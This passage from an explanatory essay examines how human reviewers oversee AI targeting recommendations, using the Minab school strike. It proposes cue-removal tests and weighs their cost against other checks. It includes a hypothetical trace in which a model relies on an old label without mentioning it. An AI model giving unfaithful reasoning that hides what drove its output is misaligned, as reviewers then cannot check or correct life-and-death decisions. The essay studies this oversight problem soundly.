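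Nobody has reported what, if anything, a language model wrote about the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cautions that available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. The case is evidence about the conditions of review, not about reasoning texts.

An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official targeting database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) adds that staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years and nobody updated the database. A model working from that database could not have taken the analyst's remark into account. Even if its trace had been faithful and had cited the classification, a reviewer reading it would not have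 learned that a colleague had contradicted that classification.

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though officials do not know why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Regardless of who was at fault, a reviewer who believes the software checks dates has little reason to check them herself.

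There were also fewer people to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the units that work to prevent civilian harm, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the site. Military doctrine also provides for *target vetting*, an optional step in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Centcom did vet targets before the war.

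### Do the volunteer results apply?

None of the experiments on reasoning texts described so far recruited targeting staff or intelligence analysts, so their exact percentages should not be applied to the officer. Unlike most of the volunteers, she has training, colleagues to ask and a legal duty to distinguish military objectives from civilian ones. Her model is also probably right more often than the models the volunteers used.

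Some of these differences could work against her. People who have just seen a run of correct recommendations are more likely to follow a wrong one, as the mammogram experiment showed. One of five reviewers may also assume that the other four have looked at the images.

Other findings depend less on who the reader is. Volunteers overlooked most of the missing steps in an explanation, and the officer's training would help her catch only some kinds of omission. She knows that people usually come and go at a headquarters, so she might notice if a justification ignored the lack of foot traffic, but her training can't show her that a model relied on a label.

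In the hiring experiment, seeing the model's reasoning made people use their own knowledge slightly less, and the same probably applies to targeting. The volunteers knew what information the model lacked, but military reviewers may not. If reviewers assume that the model has read everything, they have even less reason to trust a patrol report that contradicts it.

### What the three texts show the officer

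In the command-post case, the raw trace would lead the officer to the label if she found the sentence about it. The summary's phrase "earlier entries" would lead her there only if she were suspicious enough to open the file and look for those entries. The final justification would lead her to check the antenna and the vehicles, which are really there.

Now suppose that the model follows the label without writing about it, as models often do with simple cues. The trace might read:

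> There's an antenna on the roof and two vehicles in the yard. Not many people go in or out. A repair shop is possible, but the antenna points to communications. It's probably still a command post.

The summary would condense this and the justification would repeat its conclusion. The three texts would agree, but they all come from a single run of one model, so their agreement adds no evidence about the building. The officer could still learn that the model had considered a repair shop and had produced little argument against it. She would have to open the file herself to learn about the label, and run the model without the label to learn whether it affected the output.

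Asking a different model would not solve the problem, because two models given the same file might both rely on the same label in it. Michael praises the Pentagon's move to several models, but if ChatGPT and Grok both answered "command post", their agreement might reassure a reviewer even if both had relied on that label.

### Running the model without the label

In a *cue-removal test*, the reviewer runs the model repeatedly on the original file and on a copy without the suspected cue, then compares the answers. The test needs no trace or summary, so it works on any model the reviewer can run.

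The ten runs in the command-post case gave an extreme result. A less clear-cut file might give this one:

| Version of the file | Runs | "Command post" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the old label | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Without the old label | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The difference is 45 percentage points. To see how much of it could be chance, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two shares and *n* the number of runs of each version. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

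(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval is 0.45 ± 1.96 × √[(0.09 + 0.2475) / 20], or 0.45 ± 0.255, so the true difference is probably between about 19 and 71 percentage points. This formula is imprecise with only 20 runs and a share as high as 90%. Newcombe's method, which works better for small samples, gives about 16 to 66. Both intervals are well above zero, so the model almost certainly relies on the label to some extent, but the test can't show precisely how much.

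Narrowing the interval to 10 points in either direction would take about 130 runs of each version. With five runs of each, the margin would be about 51 points, and a difference of 45 points could easily be due to chance.

The officer can conclude that the model depends on the label and that without the label its answers would split about evenly, but not that the label decided the particular answer on her screen. If the label only pushes the model towards "command post", about 9 of the 18 answers would have been the same without it.

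The test also does not show what the building is. The 45 points would be the same whether the officer who entered the label had spoken to someone who worked in the building or had guessed. In the first case, the label could be the best evidence in the file, and the model would be right to rely on it.

A difference of zero wouldn't show that the recommendation is sound either. Targeting officials were working from images of Minab that nobody had updated in seven years, according to a New York Times report cited by the Los Angeles Times. If the images in a file are as old as the label, deleting the label still leaves the model with outdated information. The model may also still be able to read the label in a briefing that copied it.

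A reviewer also has to suspect the label before testing it. Otherwise, they would have to delete each item in turn. For a file with 12 items, that takes 13 versions, including the original, and 260 runs at 20 runs each. Two items can also each be enough to produce the recommendation, so that removing only one changes nothing. Testing all 66 pairs would take another 1,320 runs.

Software could run this test quickly, but a person with only a chat window could not. One official told Vincent that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which is separate from Maven, had no API access. Without it, someone would have to start 40 conversations by hand for the simplest version of the test, which would take two hours at three minutes each.

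An integrator could avoid much of this by building in a test for the most common cues, such as any classification that a person entered more than a week ago. The result could appear beside the recommendation as "without the earlier label: 9 of 20". The officer would not have to find time for the test or suspect a cue herself, but she would learn nothing about influences the integrator had not included.

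### Other checks and what they cost

The table compares this test with four other aids. The times are rough estimates for one recommendation.

| Check | What it can reveal | Reviewer's time | How a busy reviewer avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment recorded before the recommendation | Whether the recommendation changed her mind | 2 to 5 minutes | Enters "unclear" every time |
| The source material | False or outdated claims about the building | Seconds for dates, 5 to 15 minutes for images | Reads the justification instead |
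| Arguments for and against | Doubts that the justification leaves out | About 1 minute | Reads only the arguments for |
| Cue-removal test | Reliance on a suspected item | Seconds if software has run it, 2 hours by hand | Never asks for it |
| Stored raw trace | Reasons that the model wrote down | None on the day, up to an hour later | Has nothing to do, so nothing to avoid |

Recording a judgment first gives the officer something to compare with the recommendation, but the hiring experiment showed that this is only partial protection. She should make that judgment from this week's images before she sees the label, which could sway her as it swayed the model. Software can enforce the order by hiding the recommendation until she enters her judgment. It can't ensure that she thinks carefully, but a supervisor could spot a reviewer who always enters the same word within three seconds.

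Office culture may make a recommendation harder to check. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once. An officer in such an office would rarely see a file that a model had not already interpreted.

Of these aids, only the source material is direct evidence of what the building is. At Minab, the walls and the soccer pitch were visible from space. But several people reviewed that building over the years without correcting its classification, so opening the images is not enough if the reviewer expects to see a military site. The quickest check is to look at the date of every item and ask when a person last confirmed what the building was. In the command-post case, this takes seconds and reveals a three-week-old label.

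Software can help too. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that they have already caught some anomalies. But without figures for how many errors the functions miss, reviewers could trust them too much, as did the staff who thought Maven was already making such checks.

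A text with arguments for and against takes little time to read, but the evidence that it helps people reject wrong answers is weak. It also leaves out whatever the file leaves out, so a model that never received the 2019 remark about the school could not have listed it as an argument against the strike. If the integrator made the officer reply to each objection before approving the strike, she could not skip the text, but she would soon learn stock replies to the common objections.

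Storing raw traces costs almost nothing. A trace of 20,000 tokens takes up about 90 kilobytes, so the traces for 2,000 targets would fit in less than 200 megabytes. Getting access to the traces, which usually requires an open-weight model or a special contract, and finding someone to read them are more expensive. Storing a trace does not prevent the strike it concerns. It also doesn't show what the officer saw, so the log should record which texts she opened and for how long.

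A busy reviewer might skip these checks, which is a strong objection to them. If she has 14 minutes, she could spend all of them making a first judgment, looking carefully at the images and reading a text with arguments for and against. Someone who isn't under the same pressure could do the slower checks, as civilian-harm teams once did for some targets. Another option is for a separate team to test a random sample. Suppose labels decide one recommendation in ten, and the team runs a cue-removal test on 25 random recommendations each week. If the test always detects a label's influence, the team has a 93% chance of finding at least one case in the first week (1 − 0.9²⁵). If it finds one, the reviewers could treat every old label as suspect, though some strikes from that week might already have gone ahead.
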